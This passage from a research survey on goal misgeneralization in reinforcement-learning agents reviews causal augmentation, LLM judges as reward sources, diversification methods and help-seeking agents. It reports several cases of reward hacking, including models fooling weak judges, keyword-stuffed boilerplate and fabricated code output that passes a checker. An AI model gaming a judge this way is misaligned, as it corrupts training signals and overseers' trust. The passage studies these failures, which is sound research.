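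4. Train the agent on a mixture of the original and altered steps.

For example, suppose green cubes are always on the left of a table and red cubes on the right. Green is coded as 0, red as 1 and position as a number from 0 to 1. When changing the colour of a green cube at 0.4, the rule scores a red cube at 0.6 as 1/0.2² = 25 and one at 0.9 as 1/0.5² = 4. It copies the colour from the cube at 0.6, which creates a red cube on the left.

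The method alters relevant features as well as irrelevant ones. The prediction in step 3 is supposed to prevent the traffic-light problem by giving each altered state a new reward. The prediction model includes a causal graph, with arrows from the current state and action to the parts of the next state and reward they affect. A penalty discourages unnecessary arrows, so the designer doesn't have to list the spurious features. But if two features predict the reward equally well in training, the penalty could leave either one in the graph.

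Ding and colleagues built eight simulated tasks with a correlation in training that they reversed for testing. They divided each agent's reward by what SAC earned in the training environment, so 1 means ordinary performance there:

| Task | Situation in training | SAC in reversed test | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none at night | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
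| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow and motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Cube is green on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Stack | Cube and plate are on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | Direction of the dirty strip predicts the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
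| Door | A nearby door has a low handle, a distant one a high handle | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score in every reversed test and scored between 0.92 and 1.06 in the training environments. Some of the other robust methods did worse than plain SAC in the reversed tests. In Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swaps and to 0.51 without the causal graph, so both parts contributed.

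The share of altered data also mattered. Altering 1% of the data did not make the agents more robust, while altering 20% to 70% worked well. Above 80%, performance fell sharply in both the training and reversed environments. Ding and colleagues also concede that a swap can break a real causal relationship between parts of the state. The agents received 12 to 110 numbers describing each scene, and the researchers did not test the method on images, where no single number represents a cube's colour.

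### Giving the agent a learned causal graph

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP* (2026), use a causal graph as part of the agent's input. DSAP stands for deconfounded state abstraction for policy learning. Its agents receive a goal, such as a target position for an object, and earn reward when they reach it. A hidden cause z, such as the shape of the object, can affect both the current state s and the goal, and so create a misleading link between the state and the action a. If the designer could observe z, a standard formula would remove this link:

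P(a | do(s)) = Σ_z P(a | s, z) P(z).

The formula weights each value of z by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with s. DSAP can't observe z, so it uses a learned causal graph instead. The method fits the graph to recorded steps, with penalties for extra arrows and for cycles. A network then uses the graph to filter the state, for example by removing a block that the agent cannot move. The policy receives the filtered state, the graph and the goal.

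Wang and colleagues prove that the data identify a unique graph if the designer can observe every state variable and the action, each variable depends only on its direct causes once these are known, and no two causal effects cancel out and hide a connection. With the optimal graph, the filtered state keeps all the information about the reward's causes, so it can also be used for new rewards with the same causes.

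These conditions are hard to reconcile with the hidden cause that motivates the method. If the cause affects only which objects and goals appear, the graph may still be identifiable. If it also changes how several variables develop, as in Ding and colleagues' model, the fitted graph could contain false arrows. The theorem also doesn't determine which goal a designer meant, because DSAP gives the agent its goal directly and addresses misleading cues about how to reach it.

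The tests used a game about changing the colours of connected nodes, called Chemistry, and simulated robot tasks. The robot tests replaced the cube with a sphere in Lift, increased the table's friction in Wipe, and changed the blocks and added an immovable one in Stack. Three further tasks tested whether the agents could reuse what they had learned. The success rates are averages over ten random seeds:

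| Task | Best competing method | DSAP | DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | DSAP without state filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 90.1% | 94.6% | 77.4% | 69.6% |
| Wipe | 81.6% | 96.9% | 75.6% | 71.8% |
| Stack | 86.9% | 89.9% | 81.3% | 58.3% |
| Reach | 94.8% | 92.8% | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| Pick | 87.6% | 91.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Match | 71.6% | 85.4% | 59.5% | 50.9% |

DSAP had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but its results had standard deviations of about 7 to 11 percentage points, so its small leads in Lift, Stack and Pick are weak evidence that it is better. Another method, ICIN, assumes access to the true causal graph but scored only 61.5% in Stack, so having the right graph does not guarantee that the agent will use it well.

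### When the causal graph is wrong

Giving DSAP a wrong graph lowered its success rate by 9 to 27 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundant and spurious connections. DSAP with the wrong graph still did better than DSAP without filtering in all six tasks. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the filtering network itself, or the wrong graph may have kept some correct connections.

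The harm from an incorrect causal graph depends on which arrows are wrong. An extra arrow can leave an agent relying on a proxy. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) tested this in a small environment with a variable that had no effect on the reward but was correlated with it in training. When the researchers broke this correlation, an ordinary agent did badly, and an agent that also trained on predictions from a learned model did even worse, because the model had learned the same false connection and reproduced it in the extra training data. An agent with the correct graph did not rely on the variable.

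A missing arrow can remove something the agent needs. Suppose the delivery robot uses Ding and colleagues' method, but the graph has no arrow from the traffic light to the reward. If 95% of its recorded crossings were on green, the model will predict the average reward for crossing,

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75,

whatever colour the light is. The true reward for crossing on red is −4, so the altered data would teach the robot to run red lights. A prediction error this large would affect only one in twenty of the recorded crossings.

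High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. DSAP's graphs were at least 99.3% accurate in Chemistry and 93.7% accurate in the robot tasks. In a graph with 400 possible arrows, 93.7% accuracy would mean about 25 mistakes. If only 40 of those arrows were real, a graph with no arrows would be 90% accurate. So the designer should check the arrows into the reward individually.

In a simulator, the designer can do this by changing one variable while holding the others fixed and checking whether the reward changes. Recordings alone may not contain the necessary combinations, so the graph will depend more on the designer's assumptions. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that causal methods are only as good as the assumptions and expertise behind them.

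## Adding a judge that knows the intended goal

A designer who can't draw a reliable causal graph may still be able to describe what the agent should achieve. A language model can then judge the agent's behavior against that description, and its verdict is converted into a reward for training.

### Comparing runs through a maze

Nait El Barj and Sautory gave an early demonstration in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024). Their agent was the mouse from Langosco and colleagues' maze game. In training, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner. The researchers varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese never moved, to 10. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

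The agent trained for 50 million steps on the game's own reward, which was 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The researchers then paused training and did the following:

1. They recorded 300 runs in the training mazes and gave samples to GPT-4 as text. Each maze was a grid of numbers, followed by the squares the mouse had visited. The prompt explained that the mouse should get the cheese and asked how this goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that nothing in training separated the cheese from its location.
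2. They built mazes with the cheese anywhere, ran the agent in them without training it, and kept 158 runs of at most 50 steps. The agent had reached the cheese in 46% of them.
3. They formed 1,800 pairs of runs from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair it preferred. GPT-4 chose the run listed second 56% of the time and the one listed first 43% of the time, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
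4. They trained a reward model, a small network that scores each step of a run, to reproduce these preferences.
5. The agent resumed training in the original mazes for another 25 million steps, with the reward model replacing the game's reward or mixed with it.

If S₁ and S₂ are the total scores that the reward model gives to the two runs in a pair, its predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first run is

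P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

Training adjusts the model to minimize the preference loss

L = −Σ [μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)],

where the sum covers all the pairs, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of GPT-4's preference that went to each run. For example, if the model scores the runs 2 and 0, then P is 0.88. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if GPT-4 preferred the first run in both orders, 2.13 if it preferred the second in both, and 1.13 if its answers conflicted.

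When the agent resumed training, its reward was

R′ = λ · R_model + (1 − λ) · R_game,

so a mixing weight λ of 1 means that only the reward model counted. With this setting, the agent earned more in the test mazes than one trained for all 75 million steps on the game's reward when the region size was 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1. With λ at 0.5, the agent did no better than the ordinary one at sizes below 4. Nait El Barj and Sautory think that the game's reward drowned out the reward model's rare and mild penalties there. They describe training one agent of each kind, and identically trained agents can differ a lot, so the missing gain at size 8 may mean little.

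GPT-4 was not a very good judge of mazes. It correctly judged whether the mouse had reached the cheese in 77% of 100 runs, half of which were successful. But it solved only 10% of the mazes it tried itself, none of which needed more than three moves, so a judge can be useful without being able to do the task. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its 77% accuracy is a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

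### Whether the method avoided out-of-distribution data

Nait El Barj and Sautory say that their framework works without explicitly training the agent on out-of-distribution data. This is true of the policy, which never trained in a maze with the cheese far from the corner. But the reward model learned from 158 runs in such mazes, with the cheese placed by the same rule as in the test. The method therefore doesn't need test rewards, but it still needs levels like those in the test.

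The researchers acknowledge that training directly in the new mazes would be simpler, but they assume the designer either can't get the correct reward there or can't change the training environment. For example, a robotics team might be able to stage and film a few unusual situations but not run thousands of training episodes in them.

Someone also had to choose among GPT-4's suggestions. The sample answer in the paper lists eight situations in which the agent might fail, including larger mazes, moving walls and fake cheese. The researchers pursued the suggestion about the cheese's location, which earlier work had already shown to be the problem. A designer who didn't know that would have had to test the suggestions first.

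The judge brought no improvement at size 1, even though the reward model may well have learned to prefer the cheese to the corner. The agent then went back to mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so a reward model that favoured the corner would have scored its runs in much the same way. At larger sizes, the cheese is sometimes a few squares from the corner. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese ten steps late loses only about 1% of the game's discounted reward, but the reward model could penalize the detour much more heavily. The judge therefore seems only to have strengthened a weak signal that was already present in the training mazes.

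### A cue that sets off a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a proxy in language-model agents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whichever tools it used.

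In each experiment, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue to every factual question. It was either the tag WEB_INDEX_742, the tag REFERENCE, or an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. An agent could then do equally well by searching when a question was factual or by searching when it saw the cue. To find out which rule it had learned, they used counterfactual pairs, giving it maths questions with and without the cue, and calculated

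ΔSearch = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

They used maths questions from the training source, DeepMath, and from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems:

| Cue in training | Test questions | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | ΔSearch, in percentage points | ΔSearch after adding the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX_742 | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | 0.0 |
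| WEB_INDEX_742 | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | 0.0 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +0.2 |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +0.1 |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +0.3 |

Agents trained without a cue had a ΔSearch of at most 1.8 points. An unnecessary search often did little harm, because the agent could ignore the results. With the cue WEB_INDEX_742, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K questions but still answered 83.0% of them correctly, compared with 84.4% without the cue. Regret training would probably give little weight to such questions, since the agent loses almost no reward on them.

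The shortcut appeared only for a tool that the agent had learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths questions stayed between 45% and 50%. Attaching programming cues to the maths questions instead did not make the agent much more likely to run Python on factual questions. Search cues on the maths questions had no clear effect on Python use either. Programming cues on the factual questions raised ΔSearch by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue seems to matter as well as the agent's competence.

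The evidence for the link with competence is limited because the experiments used only two tools and one random seed per run. Something else about the two kinds of question could explain the difference. If the link is real, a designer should repeat the cue tests whenever the agent gets better at using a tool, since a shortcut could form after an early test.

### The penalty for unnecessary calls

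To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a judge, GPT-5 Nano. For each tool call, it saw the question, the tool and the agent's input to the tool. Its instructions counted a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. The agent's reward became

R = R_task − 0.5 × (number of calls judged unnecessary).

A correct answer after one unnecessary search therefore earned 0.5. After three, it earned −0.5, less than a wrong answer with no search. With this penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of the maths questions, with or without the cue. Their accuracy on maths questions with the cue was also about 2 to 10 percentage points higher than without the penalty.

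All of Yang and colleagues' results for penalized agents come from maths questions, where the agent shouldn't search anyway. They conclude that the penalty preserves task performance, but they do not report whether the agent still searched on factual questions or answered them as well as before. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have had the same ΔSearch, and a flat penalty on every search, with no judge, might have produced such an agent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent still searched when it was useful, or that the judge's knowledge was what helped.

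The training questions add to the doubt because, as described, the cue appeared only on factual questions. The judge therefore never assessed a search on a maths question with the cue. If it approved every search on a factual question, it could penalize only searches on maths questions without the cue. In the tests, trained agents searched on less than 3% of such questions. At that rate, about 200 of the 7,680 maths responses in training would have received a penalty. This may have been enough to teach the agent not to search on maths questions, and the agent may have applied that rule to maths questions with the cue. Alternatively, the judge may have rejected many searches on factual questions, which taught the agent to search less on all questions.

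The judge could plausibly over-reject because its instructions refer to a "competent model", which might know a fact that a small agent has to look up. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) ran several models ten times on each question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed that question at least once. Many questions required a tool for one model but not for another.

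Searching can still be worthwhile if the judge sometimes rejects useful searches. Suppose that searching raises the agent's chance of a correct answer from 40% to 70%, and that the judge wrongly rejects a useful search with probability e. Searching then adds 0.3 − 0.5e to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile if e is below 0.6. If the agent needs three searches for the same benefit, e must be below 0.2.

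A designer who knows the correct answers to the training questions can measure whether a tool is needed instead of asking a judge. *ToolVision* (2026) compared sixteen attempts without tools with eight attempts where tools were available, and rewarded tool use only on questions where the attempts with tools available did better. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalized extra searches only on questions that the model could answer from its own knowledge. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a penalty aimed mainly at easier questions reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% in three models, while average performance on maths and knowledge tests rose by 7% to 10% relative to ordinary training. None of these methods targeted a planted cue, but they suggest that a selective penalty can preserve useful tool calls.

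A designer who knows the cue may not need a penalty. Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the questions with answer markers were factual. On DeepMath, ΔSearch was 11.7 points when this share was 80% and zero when it was 70%. Adding the cue to some maths questions might therefore be enough, although the exact threshold is uncertain because each setting used one seed.

### Random mistakes and mistakes the agent can learn

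An unreliable judge can still give useful feedback if its mistakes are random. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that it accepts a bad response and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a good one. If these probabilities are the same for all bad and all good responses, the average reward for a response is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r,

where r is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. A judge that is wrong 23% of the time in both directions gives good responses an average reward of 0.77 and bad ones 0.23. The difference is smaller than with a perfect judge, but it still favours the right behaviour, and with enough examples the errors average out.

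Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to deal with. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a judge's error systematic when it depends on a property of the response, and calls a wrong acceptance exploitable when the agent can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. An agent that already follows a proxy meets this condition from the start. If the judge approves of runs to the corner, the agent benefits without having to discover a new behavior.

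Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these kinds of error by training language models on decimal arithmetic. They started with a program that checked the answers perfectly and added specific mistakes:

| Added mistake | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejecting correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final result |
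| Accepting wrong answers that were close to the right one | Improvement stopped early |
| Accepting anything that contained the word "Certainly" | Improvement stopped early |
| Accepting anything that contained the word "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

The two words had different effects because the models used them differently. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working, but to use "python" they wrote code and then made up its output. The checker's average error rate at the start did not predict the outcome, and a model could collapse even when the checker initially accepted wrong answers very rarely. A figure like GPT-4's 77% is therefore not enough to decide whether a judge is safe to train against.

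Wrong rejections can also do lasting damage if they concentrate on one kind of case. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When tested on new questions, the model trained with this judge refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

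Editing only the verdicts on those twelve answers, out of 750 training questions, confirmed the cause. In a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the edits raised the refusal rate for former-state capitals from 5% to 90%. The judge had created a new proxy, under which the model answered or refused based on the kind of question. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal it.

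The judge's verdicts on individual answers had much less influence on new questions. Models mostly memorized a wrongly rewarded answer for that one question, and even a judge given the right answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. This may be encouraging for correcting a proxy, because "go to the cheese" and "don't search on maths questions" are rules about kinds of situation, which seem to generalize from few examples. But a mistaken rule can generalize in the same way. If a judge rated searches about geography as unnecessary, an agent might stop making them while its average search rate still looked normal. Yue and Vance studied only short factual questions, so their results may not apply to agents that act over many steps.

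### Why more judges may not help

A vote among several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all make the same errors.

Language models are often closer to the second case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of judging model also tended to make the same mistakes. In the experiment with capitals, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers, and the two models trained with this vote refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had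 known.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after accounting for the chance agreement expected from their higher accuracy.

A judge can also share mistakes with the agent it trains. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge without the correct answer accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. A judge from another provider may reduce this bias, but it still isn't independent. GPT-4 and a small network trained only on mazes have little in common, so shared mistakes are probably a bigger risk when both judge and agent are language models.

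### When the agent learns to please the judge

Even a judge that starts out accurate can become less reliable as training changes what the agent produces. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias and random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias instead of the true reward.

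Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with two small models trained on GSM8K. The only reward came from a judge that could not see the correct answers. These are the results for the smaller model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, on questions held back from training:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Answers that were correct, before and after training |
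|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training on the correct answers didn't clearly improve this model either, so the judges don't fully explain its lack of progress. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with that training, so the weaker judges do seem to have caused the large declines in the runs that used them. Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, though even the strongest accepted some fluent solutions with a simple error, such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

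An agent can exploit a judge without breaking any rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote another model's instructions to improve its scores. The program found that the judge gave weight to certain keywords, and began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The judge had matched human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

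In the maze experiment, the reward model was trained only on runs by an earlier version of the agent, then stayed fixed for 25 million steps. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes a method that keeps training its reward model on the agent's current behaviour. Another method lets the judge check the environment directly instead of relying on a record of what the agent did. Keeping judges reliable under prolonged training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

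A designer can catch some of this by regularly comparing the judge's verdicts with known correct ones. The comparison has to include levels where the cheese is not in the corner, because a judge that wrongly treats the corner as the goal would still match the game's reward on the ordinary training mazes. A person may have to label a few dozen runs on these levels, keep them out of the judge's tuning data, and add new ones as the agent's behaviour changes.

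## Keeping several candidate goals and asking which is meant

A judge that rates every run or tool call has many chances to make a mistake. If the designer can instead narrow the possible goals to two or three, one reliable answer about which is meant may be enough. Diversification produces this shortlist by training several models that all fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Someone then chooses between them, or the agent acts in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

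### Training candidates that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method called DivDis for classifying images and text. In their running example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model could label them by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one network with several heads, which share most of the network but make separate predictions. Training minimizes

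Σ_i E_i + λ Σ_(i≠j) I_ij.

Here E_i is the error of head i on the labelled training photographs, so every head has to fit them. I_ij is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on a second, unlabelled set of photographs, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. λ sets the weight of this mutual information term. An optional extra term discourages a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled photograph.

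The unlabelled photographs come from the test distribution. Suppose they show both animals equally often on both backgrounds:

| Head 1 follows | Head 2 follows | Share of photographs where they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 0% | 0.69 |
| Background | Background, with the answers swapped | 100% | 0.69 |
| Background | Animal | 50% | 0 |

The middle row shows why rewarding disagreement alone is not enough. A head that swaps the answers on the unlabelled photographs always disagrees but still relies on the background.

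A person can choose a head by labeling a few photographs, either those on which the heads disagree most or a random sample. They can also look at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on. This second method works on training images and needs no test labels, but the person has to know which region should matter.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every training waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. The chosen head was 82.4% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they trained two separate networks and chose between them in the same way, accuracy was 36.0%. Training several models is therefore not enough, because they may all learn the same proxy. In tests with a perfect spurious correlation, DivDis with 4 labelled test images also did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

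### When the shortlist leaves out the intended goal

The unlabelled data have to break the spurious correlation in enough of the examples. If 90% of the unlabelled photographs showed the usual pairing of animal and background, a head that correctly classified the animal and a head that classified the background would agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information would be 0.37, so DivDis would push their predictions further apart and might make the first head less accurate.

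Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. DivDis worked best when the spurious feature matched the correct answer in half of the unlabelled images. A similar method, D-BAT, worked best when the feature never matched. Away from these match rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Neither method can help if the feature always matches the correct answer.

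Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little about the heads' accuracy. With two test cases and two possible answers each, one head could be right only on the first case, another only on the second, and a third on neither. Any two of these heads agree on at most one case, yet none is more than 50% accurate. Their theorem extends this to larger test sets, with almost twice as many heads as test cases.

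In practice, the network's biases have to favour useful candidates. On two image datasets, replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Adding more heads did not eliminate the difference.

An alternative is to keep all the heads and give more weight to those that make fewer errors on a small set of test examples. HyRe, the version in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), makes each head's weight proportional to exp(−number of errors). If there were only two heads, and after five examples one had made no errors and the other three, their weights would be 95% and 5%.

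They applied this to reward models that score language models' answers. One such model was 88.4% accurate on a standard test, and a version with 100 equally weighted heads scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads with five labelled examples from each group of test questions raised this to 88.5%, and ten examples raised it to 89.7%. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, so ten examples per group were not enough to find them. Reweighting did not help on four other datasets, where the inputs had changed. They suspect that none of the heads had learned the right behaviour, in which case no weighting could recover it.

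### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

These experiments concern prediction. Armstrong and colleagues applied diversification to an agent, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), worked as follows in CoinRun:

1. The agent trained in ordinary levels, where ACE could see which situations earned reward.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right, and stored images from the first 50 time steps. It received no rewards there.
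3. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and picked the one showing the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in displaced-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

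They also trained a "prudent" agent that skipped step 4 and maximized the average of the two candidates. In displaced-coin levels, its results fell between those of the standard agent and the agent trained after the human choice:

| Agent | Coins collected | Difference from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | +3.63 points |
| Agent maximizing the average of both rewards | 65.42% | +9.92 points |
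| Agent trained after the human choice | 71.70% | +16.20 points |

The agent's behaviour supports the claim that its goal had changed. In a level where the standard agent got stuck at the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. It still missed 28% of coins, and the paper doesn't report how many of those misses were deaths and how many were failures to seek the coin.

ACE used no rewards from the test levels, but it used observations from them, and the agent practised there. It therefore meets only the relaxed condition that allows unlabelled test data. A designer who can't access the test environment before deployment could not follow this procedure.

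The person in step 4 supplied the decisive information. Armstrong and colleagues expect a future version to make this choice itself, but it would still need some other evidence of what the designer meant.

The result is also hard to check because ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't see how it arrived at exactly the two goals that earlier work had identified. Its developer, Aligned AI, ran the test itself, on only one task. The paper's suggestion that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation" goes far beyond what this experiment can support.

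### Acting before anyone has chosen

The prudent agent shows that it can be useful to pursue two candidate goals at once. Whether this is safe depends on whether the goals conflict. For example, suppose a laboratory robot learned to clear flasks that were always both glass and empty. It now finds a full glass flask and an empty plastic one. The designer meant either "clear glass flasks" or "clear empty flasks", and clearing the right flask is worth 1. The robot maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards:

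| Situation | What the robot does | Return if "glass" was meant | Return if "empty" was meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can clear both, and clearing the wrong flask costs nothing | Clears both | 1 | 1 |
| It has time for only one | Clears either one, for example the glass flask | 1 | 0 |
| It can clear both, but the wrong one costs 0.5 | Clears both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It can clear both, but the wrong one costs 5 | Clears neither | 0 | 0 |

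Averaging is completely safe only in the first situation. When the robot has time for only one flask, it can't satisfy both goals, and the average gives no reason to prefer either. In the last situation, averaging prevents harm, but the robot does nothing useful. Asking the designer would give a return of 1 every time.

Averaging also depends on the penalty for clearing a wrong flask. The robot never saw a wrong flask in training, so it can't tell from its rewards whether that penalty is 0.5 or 5. If the learned candidates underestimate it, the robot will clear both flasks when it should have left them alone.

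In CoinRun, an agent can achieve both goals only by reaching the right end first and then going back for the coin, because collecting the coin ends the level. The longer route gives the agent more chances to die or run out of time, which may partly explain why the prudent agent collected fewer coins than the agent trained after the human choice.

Planning under several possible rewards predates these experiments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete definition. Two rewards that would produce similar behaviour in the training environment count as equally likely to be the intended one.

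They write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. If w is a list of possible intended weights, its probability after seeing the designer's reward is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w, and φ lists the features that a robot following the written reward would collect in training. β measures how good we assume the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every behaviour score highly. If training contained no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whatever the robot does, so the formula leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as it was at the start.

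Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and crossing one lava square instead of going around it gains 0.4 points from the shorter trip. Crossing is then worth +0.4 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average reward drives into the lava. A robot that maximizes the worst-case reward goes around, because crossing could be worth −9.6. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore combines the formula with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions of this planning, including maximizing the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole path.

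One of the original test environments closely resembles a proxy problem. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Such a target isn't always available, and worst-case planning over a wide range of rewards can make a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even if harmless. The method also needs an explicit list of features and a planner, while CoinRun agents learn their behaviour directly from pixels.

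### How an agent decides to ask

If no action is acceptable under every candidate goal, the agent can ask for help during use. Someone else can then take over before the proxy causes a mistake, although this doesn't change what the agent has learned. The agent has to recognize when it needs help.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun. An agent trained on displaced coins acted as the expert. Whenever the ordinary agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one time step. The researchers tried two ways to detect unfamiliar situations:

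- **Uncertainty about the action.** The agent asks when no action seems clearly best, for instance when its most likely action has a probability below a threshold.
- **Unusual observations.** A separate network, called Deep SVDD, learns to map training observations close to a central point. The agent asks when a new observation lands too far from it. The input can be the raw image or the agent's own internal representation of it.

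With both methods, the agent collected more coins than it did alone. But asking at random times worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its action, and about as well as asking when it detected an unusual observation. The agents that asked when uncertain mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin, and rarely when they met the coin.

### Why a proxy-following agent may not ask

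An agent that has learned to move right has no reason to be uncertain when it sees a coin in the middle of a level. If it normally gives moving right a probability of 95%, and the coin has no influence on it, the probability is still 95% beside the coin. If it asks only when that probability falls below 80%, it won't ask there. It becomes uncertain at the wall, where moving right no longer works and the level hasn't ended.

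The request rates provide some evidence for this explanation. The researchers set each threshold from the agent's uncertainty in training, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would trigger a request in about 20% of training steps. In the displaced-coin levels, the share of steps with a request was very close to the chosen percentile. By this measure, the agent was about as uncertain in the test levels as in the training levels.

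To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers to decide when to ask, training them directly on displaced-coin levels. The controller given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin visible and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the test levels often had coins. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representation doesn't capture the coin at all.

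Both controllers did very well, even though one of them apparently couldn't detect the coin. A higher score with an expert's help is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognizes when its proxy fails, because the expert may just be steering it at useful moments.

### What a query costs

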